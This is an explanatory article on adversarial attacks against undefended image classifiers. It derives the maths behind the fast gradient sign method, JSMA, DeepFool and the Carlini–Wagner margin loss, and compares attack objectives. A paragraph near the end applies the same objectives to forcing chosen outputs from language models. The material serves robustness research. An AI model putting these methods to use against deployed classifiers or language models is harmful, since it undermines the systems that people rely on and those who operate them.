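# Why Adversarial Attacks Succeed Against Undefended Neural Networks, and How They Specify the Output They Want

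## Classifier outputs, small input changes and undefended networks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a neural network's input so that the network's output is wrong, although a person would judge the changed input the same way as the original. In the standard case, image classification, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of a photograph that the network labels correctly, and the network then gives it a different label, often one the attacker chose in advance. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists similar attacks on speech recognition, malware detection and facial recognition, but most published work concerns images.

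Such attacks raise the practical question of how to turn "make this a dog" into a function that a computer can optimise, and the theoretical question of why a network that does very well on ordinary photographs misclassifies one after a change that a person barely notices, or doesn't notice at all. The answers to both depend on how a classifier gets from pixels to a label.

### From pixels to a predicted class

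A grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files often store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels spaced 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. This is why many papers give the size of an attack as a multiple of 1/255.

The network passes this list, $x$, through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer gives one number per class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the logits as $Z(x)$ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A logit can take any value, positive or negative,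 and means little on its own.

The softmax function turns the logits into confidences, which are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and fox, produces the logits (4, 2, 1) for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives confidences of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest confidence, here cat.

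Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The confidences depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of (104, 102, 101) would give the same three confidences. The cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit, which makes the cat confidence $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the dog confidence. An attacker who wants "dog" has to raise the dog logit relative to the cat logit by more than 2 and keep the fox logit below the dog logit. The inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit form the decision boundary.

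The softmax values called "confidence" have the form of probabilities, and people often treat them as such, but the formula does not guarantee that a network is right 84 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.84.

### Training moves the weights, an attack moves the pixels

Training needs a loss that is low when the network does well. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the labelled class. If the photograph above is labelled "cat", its loss is $-\ln 0.844$, about 0.17. With the label "dog" the loss would be 2.17, and with "fox" 3.17. The loss approaches zero as the confidence in the labelled class approaches one, and grows without limit as that confidence approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training images small.

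Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the cost as $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for its label. This notation shows that the cost depends on the image as well as the weights. In a network with one weight $w$, one pixel $x$ and the score $wx$, the score's derivative with respect to the weight is $x$, which is used in training, and its derivative with respect to the pixel is $w$, which is used in an attack.

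In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation computes both. It starts at the logits. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each logit is that class's confidence, minus one for the labelled class. In the example this gives −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, so raising the cat logit lowers the cost and raising either of the others increases it. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers using the chain rule. At each layer it can compute how the cost changes with the layer's weights and with the layer's inputs. During training, the software uses the weight derivatives to adjust the weights, and needs the input derivatives only to continue to the previous layer.

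The first layer's inputs are the pixels. An attacker holds the weights fixed and extends the calculation to these inputs to get the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$. Each entry gives the rate at which the cost changes as one pixel value increases. The attacker can therefore use the same method that trains a classifier to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

An attacker needs the network's architecture and all its weights, known as white-box access, to compute the input gradient exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and defend this as realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute network, attack that, and transfer the result to the original network. White-box access is also useful for studying why attacks succeed, because it rules out the attacker's ignorance of the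 network as the reason an attack failed.

### What counts as a small change

Researchers measure the change, the altered image minus the original, with a norm. The three common ones are:

- $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ;
- $L_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single value.

In a strip of four grey pixels, brightening one pixel by 0.4 gives a change with an $L_0$ of 1, an $L_2$ of 0.4 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.4. Brightening all four by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ of 4, an $L_2$ of 0.2 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.1. Which change is smaller depends on the norm. A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the maximum size of the change, measured in the norm the researcher has chosen.

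*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) gives 8/255 as a typical budget for the $L_\infty$ norm. With this budget, every value in the image can change by up to 0.031 at the same time. For a thumbnail with 3,072 values, the combined change can reach an $L_2$ distance of 1.74.

These norms are imperfect proxies for what people can see, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge when they adopt them. A slight rotation, for example, changes nearly every pixel value, but a viewer hardly notices it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined two thumbnails that other researchers had rotated and shifted. The changes were very large by all three norms. In each thumbnail, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed from the original, and the largest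 change was at least 0.87 of the full range.

The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. Sharif and his co-authors asked 399 people to name what they saw in digits and small photographs. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to try to fool only a network, and the last saw images altered to try to fool both the network and the viewer. The two sets of altered images were at a similar distance from the originals.

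| Norm and size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, changes aimed at the network | Correct, changes aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, 4 to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, distance 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3 per cent figure comes from digits that a member of the team edited by hand until they resembled other digits. The study shows that a budget can permit changes that people see and are misled by, but Sharif and colleagues say it doesn't show that ordinary attacks make such changes. Their budgets for photographs were also large (an $L_\infty$ of 0.1 is about three times 8/255), and they concede that lower thresholds might leave people unaffected.

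At lower thresholds, the result depends on whether viewers are asked to name the object or to detect tampering, which is harder. Redgrave and Czajka found that people asked to detect tampering almost always missed the smallest changes and caught larger ones with some consistency. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) studies changes that hinder image generators from imitating a person's photographs, and includes a small user study with 30 pairs of original and altered pictures per budget. Participants were wrong 12 per cent of the time at 16/255, 39 per cent at 8/255 and 65 per cent at 4/255, which the paper counts as chance level.

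Software measures of image distance suggest much the same about 8/255. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at that budget scored 0.067 on LPIPS, a learned measure on which higher means more different. Cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it scored 0.074, and resaving it as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006. The paper calls the change small but does not claim it is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, cautions that a low LPIPS score is evidence of low measured distortion but does not firmly establish what a person would notice.

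A change of 8/255 is small, but some people will spot it on some images. Attacks can succeed with much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand classes, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer can detect.

### What "undefended" means

An undefended network is one trained only to do well on ordinary data. Redgrave and Czajka use such networks as their baseline, with no adversarial methods at any stage of training. Developers of an undefended network may still have used weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random units during training) to help it do well on new photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that such generic measures do little against adversarial examples.

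They also point out that ordinary training does not require a network to resist small input changes. The average cross-entropy over a set of photographs depends on the network's outputs for those photographs. It does not directly constrain the outputs for slightly changed versions of them, so a network can reach a very low cross-entropy whatever it outputs for those versions.

A defence tries to add such a requirement. In adversarial training, the developers attack the network while it is learning and train it on the altered images with their correct labels. Defensive distillation, another early defence, trains a second network on the softened confidence scores of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner later devised attacks that succeeded against it every time. A distilled network still counts as defended, even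 though its defence failed. The two networks in the study by Sharif and colleagues were among the most resistant of their day, so the study's figures are informative about human viewers but much less so about undefended networks.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that set off this research. ICLR (2024), a machine-learning conference, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award. Attacks on classifiers were already familiar. Serban and colleagues trace them back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing the wording of e-mails. A group around Battista Biggio also reported attacks with small, crafted changes at about the same time as Szegedy's. The new finding in the 2013 paper was how little it took to fool a deep image-recognition network.

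Szegedy's group studied whether single units in a trained network carry meaning of their own. Earlier work had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most. The group found that random combinations of units gave collections that looked just as coherent, and concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations. The group also studied stability, which is whether a small change to the input can produce a large change in the output.

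They tested stability on three kinds of data. For handwritten digits from MNIST, they used several small networks. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they used AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time. For YouTube images, they used a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million of them without labels, and added a simple car detector to it. For each image, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They report that for every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

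In the published examples, AlexNet classifies every altered photograph as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 photographs, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.006508, which is fewer than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Fooling the digit networks took more distortion, around 0.06. Two of those networks misclassified only 1.64 and 1.54 per cent of test digits. Heavy weight decay on a purely linear digit classifier raised the distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

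Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors on those two digit networks. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, it caused errors on 5 and 4.3 per cent of the images. The adversarial changes therefore defeat the network because of their direction rather than their size. The optimiser finds directions that random noise almost never hits.

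This surprised people because a network that correctly labels thousands of unfamiliar photographs seems to have learned what makes a cat a cat, and a faint speckle over the picture doesn't change that. Szegedy and colleagues described the common assumption that a network will keep giving the right class a high probability for images close enough to a training image, and their experiments contradicted it. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on separate data, so the errors were unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work well only on the kinds of images they normally receive.

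A network can score 98 per cent on the test set and 0 per cent on slightly altered copies of it. This is possible because test accuracy is an average over images from the same source as the training data, and that source almost never produces an adversarial example. Researchers now separately report robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack. Szegedy's group speculated that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every point on the number line. They added that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

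## How the aim of an attack is written as a wanted output

The search that turned AlexNet's photographs into ostriches needed a function to optimise, and so does nearly every later attack. The shared problem is to find a small change $d$ to an image $x$ such that the network's output at $x+d$ equals an output $q$ of the attacker's choosing. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wrote it as

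$$\min_{d}\ \lVert d\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+d)=q$$

Here $F$ is the whole network, including the softmax, so $q$ is a list of confidences, one per class. The photograph in the earlier example had logits of (4, 2, 1) for cat, dog and fox, and confidences of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. An attacker who wants the network to output "fox" would set $q$ to (0, 0, 1).

The equation has no exact solution for that $q$, because softmax turns finite logits into numbers strictly between zero and one. Papernot's algorithm therefore stops as soon as the wanted class has the highest confidence. Most other attacks use the same looser test.

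### Four goals

Papernot and colleagues list four things an attacker might want from a classifier:

- confidence reduction, where the confidence in the predicted class falls;
- misclassification, where the predicted class becomes any class but the original;
- targeted misclassification, where an input of any kind gets one chosen class;
- source/target misclassification, where an image of one particular class gets another particular class.

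One change to the logits can serve several of these goals. Raising the dog logit from 2 to 3.95 cuts the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.50 without changing the prediction, which is confidence reduction. Raising it slightly above 4 changes the prediction to "dog", which is misclassification. It is also source/target misclassification if the attacker wanted "dog".

The distinction between the last two goals in the list has changed over the years. Papernot and colleagues used "targeted misclassification" for inputs such as a set of speckles that a network labels as a digit, with no real digit to start from. *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead uses the term for attacks that make a network label every input "cat", and keeps "source/target" for attacks that do this only to dogs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats "source-target"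 and "targeted" as two names for one attack, as most researchers now do. It also gives an example in which only one pair of classes matters, a malware detector whose makers worry about malicious programs passing as benign but may not care about benign programs being flagged as malicious.

Yuan, He and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples* (2017) that with only two classes, aiming for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) is the same as aiming for a chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). With more classes, an attacker who would accept any error can run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the result that changes the input least. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker for this reason and leave them out. To show how much the choice of target matters, they report attacks on a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. ImageNet has too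 many classes to attack each one, so they sampled 100 targets per image.

### What "altering the cost function" means

An adversarial attack leaves the network's weights fixed. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits them from its notation for that reason, writing the cost as $J(x, y)$. The attacker changes the function computed from the output, the label put into that function, or whether to raise or lower its value. People sometimes describe this as altering the network's cost function, which can wrongly suggest tampering with its training.

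The simplest option is to keep the training cost and raise it for the true label. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every value in the image by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the input gradient. If the cost is linear, no other step within the same $L_\infty$ budget raises it more. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as "undoing training". The attacker can't choose which wrong class the network outputs. That hardly matters for ten digits, but ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, and Kurakin and colleagues found the resulting errors uninteresting, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another.

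They therefore put a different label into the same cost and lowered it:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

For the target $t$, they chose the class with the lowest confidence on the original image, which gives errors like a dog labelled as an airplane. Their version repeats the step many times. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives the single-step form above and also tries a random class as the target. The two signs are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner, who consider only targeted attacks, write the fast gradient sign method with a minus, although the original has a plus.

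An attacker can also replace the training loss with a new function. Van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, use single logits, lowering the largest, raising the second largest or raising the smallest. In the example, this means pushing cat down, dog up or fox up. These functions are easy to interpret but incomplete, because the prediction depends on differences between logits. Raising the fox logit by 3 does not bring fox any closer to overtaking cat if the cat logit also rises by 3. In an attack with many steps, software that lowers whichever logit is currently largest will start pushing dog back down once dog overtakes cat, so the attacker has to fix the class at the start or stop in time.

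### Why the label itself cannot serve as the function

A gradient-based optimiser can't optimise the predicted class directly, because the prediction is a step function of the pixels. As the fox logit climbs from 1 to 3.9, the predicted class stays "cat", and then it jumps to "fox". Its derivative is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where it is undefined, so it can't be used to find which pixel to change.

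Szegedy and colleagues met this problem in 2013. They wanted the smallest change $r$, in the $L_2$ norm, for which the classifier outputs a chosen label $l$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They call the exact computation hard in general, and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_{r}\ c\,\lvert r\rvert + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\ l) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

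The loss is the network's own training loss for the label $l$, typically cross-entropy. It falls gradually as the image approaches the region that the network labels $l$. The constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalized. The group solved the problem for a series of values of $c$ and checked each time whether the label had changed. The result is an approximation because a network's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region). With a convex loss, this method would find the exact answer.

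Szegedy et al. call for the smallest $c$ that works, which looks like a mistake. In their formula $c$ multiplies the distance, so a larger $c$ means a smaller change, and the largest $c$ that still succeeds gives the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner multiply the other term by $c$, solving $\min \lVert d\rVert + c\,f(x+d)$, so the smallest $c$ that works is the right choice in their version.

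A toy case shows what $c$ does in their version. Suppose the attacker can vary only one number $r$, and the cat logit's lead over the fox logit is $3 - 20r$, so they tie at $r = 0.15$. Let $f$ be this lead while it is positive and zero otherwise, and minimise $r^2 + c f$. While cat leads, setting the derivative to zero gives $r = 10c$. With $c = 0.01$ the search stops at $r = 0.1$, where cat still leads by 1. With $c = 0.015$ it just reaches the boundary. A larger $c$ gives the same answer, because $f$ is zero beyond the boundary and increasing $r$ further would only increase $r^2$.

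When Carlini and Wagner varied $c$, the weight on $f$, in attacks on a digit classifier, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with more distortion than necessary, because the large weight on $f$ made the first steps move towards the target regardless of distance. They choose $c$ by binary search. The smallest value that worked gave a distortion within 5 per cent of the best they could find in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases.

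Other attacks reverse the problem by fixing a limit on the size of the change and minimising the function within it, $\min f(x+d)$ such that $\lVert d\rVert \le \epsilon$. Yuan and colleagues classify attacks by whether they minimise the size of the change or only limit it. The result of the first type is the distance to the nearest error the attack found, and the result of the second is whether it found an error within a given distance.

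### From the wanted output back to the pixels

Cross-entropy works for any wanted output $q$ whose entries sum to one, not just for a single class:

$$J = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

If $q$ puts everything on the target, this reduces to $-\ln p_t$. To differentiate it, note that the softmax formula gives $\ln p_i = Z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{Z_j}$. Substituting this, and using the fact that the $q_i$ sum to one, gives

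$$J = \ln \sum_j e^{Z_j} - \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $Z_k$ is $e^{Z_k} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. The derivative of the second is $q_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

The gradient at the output layer is the present output minus the wanted one, and it vanishes only where the two agree.

For the cat photograph with fox as the target, the loss is 3.17, and its gradient with respect to the cat, dog and fox logits is (0.844, 0.114, −0.958). To lower the loss, the attacker moves against the gradient, raising the fox logit, lowering the cat logit almost as strongly and lowering the dog logit a little. The three entries sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged.

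The attacker controls pixels rather than logits, and the chain rule makes the connection. For pixel $m$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_m} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_m}$$

If brightening a pixel changes the cat, dog and fox logits at rates of −2, 1 and 3, the cost changes at a rate of 0.844 × (−2) + 0.114 × 1 − 0.958 × 3, or about −4.45. Brightening the pixel by 0.01 lowers the cost by roughly 0.04, so the attacker brightens it.

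If the other two logits stay fixed, the fox logit ties with the cat logit after a rise of 3, but the confidence in fox is then only 0.47. For a confidence of 0.9, $e^{Z_3}$ must be nine times the sum of the other two exponentials, or 9 × 61.99 ≈ 557.9, so the fox logit must rise by 5.32 to reach 6.32. In practice, the other logits also change. If the cat logit fell by the same amount as the fox logit rose, a change of about 3.4 in each would be enough to reach 0.9.

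The formula also shows that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network's confidence in the label used in the loss rises. At a fox confidence of 0.9, the fox entry of the gradient has shrunk from −0.958 to −0.1. It never reaches zero, so an optimiser keeps adding distortion to gain confidence that the attacker may not need. An untargeted attack can have the opposite problem, a gradient that is very small at the start. If the network starts with a confidence of 0.999 in the true label, no entry of the gradient exceeds 0.001 in size. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does not by itself weaken the step.

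### The margin loss and the confidence it guarantees

Carlini and Wagner built their attack on a function of the logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the strongest rival's logit minus the target's. In the example it is 4 − 1 = 3, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (1, 0, −1). The dog entry is 0 unless dog becomes the strongest rival. The gradient keeps its size until the target's logit exceeds every rival's by $\kappa$. The function then stays at its minimum of $-\kappa$, and the optimiser only has to reduce the distortion.

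The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) thus sets how decisive the error should be. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting of their main experiments, a bare tie is enough. A positive value translates into a minimum confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{Z_t}$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{Z_i - Z_t}}$$

Once the function is at its floor, each of the $K-1$ other logits lies at least $\kappa$ below the target, so no term in the sum exceeds $e^{-\kappa}$, and

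$$p_t \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

For ten classes and $\kappa = 5$, the sum is at most 9 × 0.00674, or 0.061, so the confidence is at least 0.94. This guarantee holds only if the solver reaches the floor, which it may not do if $c$ is too small. The bound is exact only when all the rivals tie at 5 behind. If one rival is exactly 5 behind and the rest are far lower, the confidence is 0.993.

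The same $\kappa$ guarantees a much lower confidence when there are many classes. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of only 0.13, and guaranteeing 0.9 requires a lead of about 9.1, compared with 4.4 for ten classes. Carlini and Wagner raise $\kappa$ mainly so that examples made on an ordinary network also fool a distilled one.

An attacker who sees only confidences can still use this function, because $\ln p_i - \ln p_t = Z_i - Z_t$ once the shared denominator cancels. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack called ZOO that uses the margin in this form. It estimates each derivative by slightly raising and then lowering one pixel value and comparing the outputs, so a full gradient for a thumbnail with 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries. The function an attacker optimises and the method for optimising it are therefore separate choices, and the literature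 contains many combinations.

### Six attacks side by side

Kurakin and colleagues make the fast gradient sign method iterative by taking small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On the 0 to 255 scale, they move each pixel by 1 per step and take the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps. For $\epsilon = 8$ this gives ten steps, enough to change a pixel by the full 8. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Madry and colleagues with pointing out that this is projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a step and then returns to the nearest permitted point. Kurakin and colleagues stress that neither the single-step nor the iterative method guarantees an error.

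Papernot's Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) differentiates the network's outputs rather than the training loss. Papernot's team motivates this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. When one input is 1 and the other rises from 0.37 to 0.43, the output jumps from 0.11 to 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0 and so the correct answer is still 0. Elsewhere the output is almost flat. The derivatives show where the output changes this sharply, and therefore which inputs are worth changing.

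For an image, JSMA computes how each pixel affects the target's score and how it affects the sum of all the other scores. It looks for pixels that raise the target's score and lower the sum of the others, ranks them by the product of the two effects, changes the best ones by a fixed amount and repeats the process. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack picks them in pairs. In Papernot's example, one pixel has effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the rest, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has effects of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their combined effects of 4.5 and −5.9 meet both. These numbers are possible only if the scores are logits, because confidences sum to one and a pixel's effect on the other classes would be exactly the reverse of its effect on the target. Carlini and Wagner confirm that the original attack used logits and that its inventors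 switched to confidences when they tested distilled networks. On a digit classifier, JSMA reached the chosen class 97.1 per cent of the time and changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average.

*DeepFool* (2015) treats each logit as a linear function near the image, which makes the boundary between the current class and each rival a flat surface. The distance to each surface is the gap between the two logits divided by the $L_2$ length of the gap's gradient, and DeepFool moves the image to the nearest surface. In the cat photograph, the gaps are 2 for dog and 3 for fox. If the gradients have lengths of 4 and 10, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves toward fox even though dog has the higher logit. Because the network isn't really linear, DeepFool then recomputes the gaps and gradients at the new point and repeats the process until the class changes. The network's geometry determines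 the final class, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that an attacker cannot give DeepFool a target.

Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack combines the margin loss with the squared distance. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, it optimises a new variable $w$ and sets the pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$. Clipping after every step would also keep pixels in range, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The result must still be rounded to the 256 levels of an image file, which can undo some of the effect when the changes are tiny. The attack then repairs the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed in their tests.

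| Attack | Wanted output | Function | Constraint | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | A chosen class | Cross-entropy for that class, plus weighted distance | Pixels between 0 and 1 | L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, with a search over $c$ |
| Fast gradient sign | Any wrong class | Cross-entropy for the true label, raised | $L_\infty$ budget | One signed gradient step |
| Iterative gradient | Any wrong class, or the least likely one | Cross-entropy, raised for the true label or lowered for the least likely | $L_\infty$ budget, valid pixels | Many small signed steps with clipping |
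| JSMA | A chosen class | Rise in the target's score times fall in the others' | Cap on the number of changed pixels | Greedy choice of pixel pairs |
| DeepFool | Any wrong class | Linearised gaps between logits | None fixed; seeks the smallest $L_2$ change | Repeated moves to the nearest linearised boundary |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | A chosen class, with a lead of $\kappa$ | Margin loss, plus squared distance | Pixels between 0 and 1, through $\tanh$ | Adam, an optimiser common in training, with a binary search over $c$ |

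Carlini and Wagner also adapt their attack to the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so for $L_0$ they run the $L_2$ attack, freeze the pixels that contributed least, and run it again on the rest. For $L_\infty$ they penalise every pixel change above a threshold and keep lowering the threshold. The attacks in the table differ in four respects at once, so finding out which function is better requires an experiment that varies only the function, rather than a comparison of two whole attacks.

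### Aims that involve the whole output

An attacker can also use $q$ to specify particular confidences for all $K$ classes. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this imposes $K-1$ conditions. The logits respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, so a ten-class network that classifies 32×32 colour images gives nine approximately linear equations in 3,072 unknowns. If the linearized equations are independent, they have infinitely many solutions, and the attacker can take the smallest. The size of that solution depends on the network, as does whether the linear approximation still holds for a change that large.

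Baluja and Fischer used some of this freedom in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). They trained a second network to turn an ordinary image into an adversarial one, and built the wanted output from the classifier's own confidences. They set the target's confidence to the highest existing confidence multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ greater than one, kept the other confidences, and rescaled the list to sum to one. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and fox as the target, the cat photograph's confidences become (0.379, 0.051, 0.569). Fox now ranks first, and the ratio of cat to dog is unchanged. Reaching this output only requires raising the fox logit from 1 to about 4.41, whereas no finite change to the logits would reach $q = (0, 0, 1)$. The second network's training loss adds the distance between the original and adversarial images to the distance between the actual and wanted outputs. Once trained,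 the network produces each adversarial image in a single pass, without a search for each one.

Ordered top-$k$ attacks specify which classes should take the top $k$ places and in what order. ImageNet results often count an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest, so an ordinary targeted attack that only pushes the true class down to second place fails by that standard. Zhang and Wu (2019) therefore designed a full list of wanted confidences in the right order and optimized the perturbation to match it. To get fox first, dog second and cat last, one might choose $q$ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for cat, dog and fox. The gradient $p - q$ is then (0.744, −0.186, −0.558), so a step against it lowers the score for cat and raises the other two. The attacker cares only about the order, but $q$ also fixes the gaps between the confidences, and a poor choice of gaps can make the problem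 unnecessarily hard.

The wanted output can be a set of activations in an inner layer instead of the network's final output. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour's group that changes an image, under an $L_\infty$ limit on the pixels, so that its activations in an inner layer resemble those of a different image.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the class

Confidence reduction was on Papernot's list in 2015, but the survey *Adversarial Examples: A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018) still found no work on it in the adversarial-example literature. Yet many systems act on the confidence as well as the class. For example, a clinic might accept a network's readings when their confidence is above 0.8 and send the rest to a doctor.

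Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked this use of confidence. Their method lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, without changing any prediction. In the running example, raising the dog logit by 1.95 lowers the confidence of a correct "cat" from 0.84 to 0.50 and sends the image to the doctor unnecessarily. If the animal is really a dog, raising the cat logit by 2.9 lifts the confidence of the wrong prediction "cat" to 0.99, so the error goes unchecked. Accuracy stays the same under this attack, so a test based only on predicted classes would not detect it.

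Most of this also applies to language models. Their output layer gives one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the gradient at the output is again $p - q$. A wanted output is usually a sequence of tokens, and its loss is the sum of the cross-entropies at each position. The input differs more because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened by 0.01. A gradient can therefore only indicate which replacements might help, and there is no agreed measure of a small change. Language models also have far more classes. With 100,000 possible tokens, a lead of 5 in the logits guarantees a confidence of only 0.0015, and guaranteeing 0.9 takes a lead of nearly 14.

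## Controlled comparisons of attack objectives

Before choosing the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner tested different objective functions while keeping the solver and distance measure fixed.

### Seven objectives on an undefended digit classifier

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven attack objectives on an undefended MNIST classifier with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Each objective was meant to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class. Each was paired with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1: the change of variables through $\tanh$, clipping the pixels after every step, and clipping them inside the objective. The third method lets the optimiser push a value far above 1 while the network still receives 1. The optimiser can then get stuck, because small changes to that value no longer affect the output, so the output's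 derivative with respect to it is zero.

For each combination, they attacked 1,000 instances and searched for the best weight $c$ in 20 rounds, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser per round. The table gives the mean $L_2$ distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The target is a random wrong class except in the last column.

| Objective | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step | Change of variables, hardest target |
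|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$: margin between confidences | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$: smoothed version of $f_2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$: shortfall of the target's confidence from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) | 3.55 (24%) |
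| $f_5$: a logarithm of the target's confidence | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| $f_6$: margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
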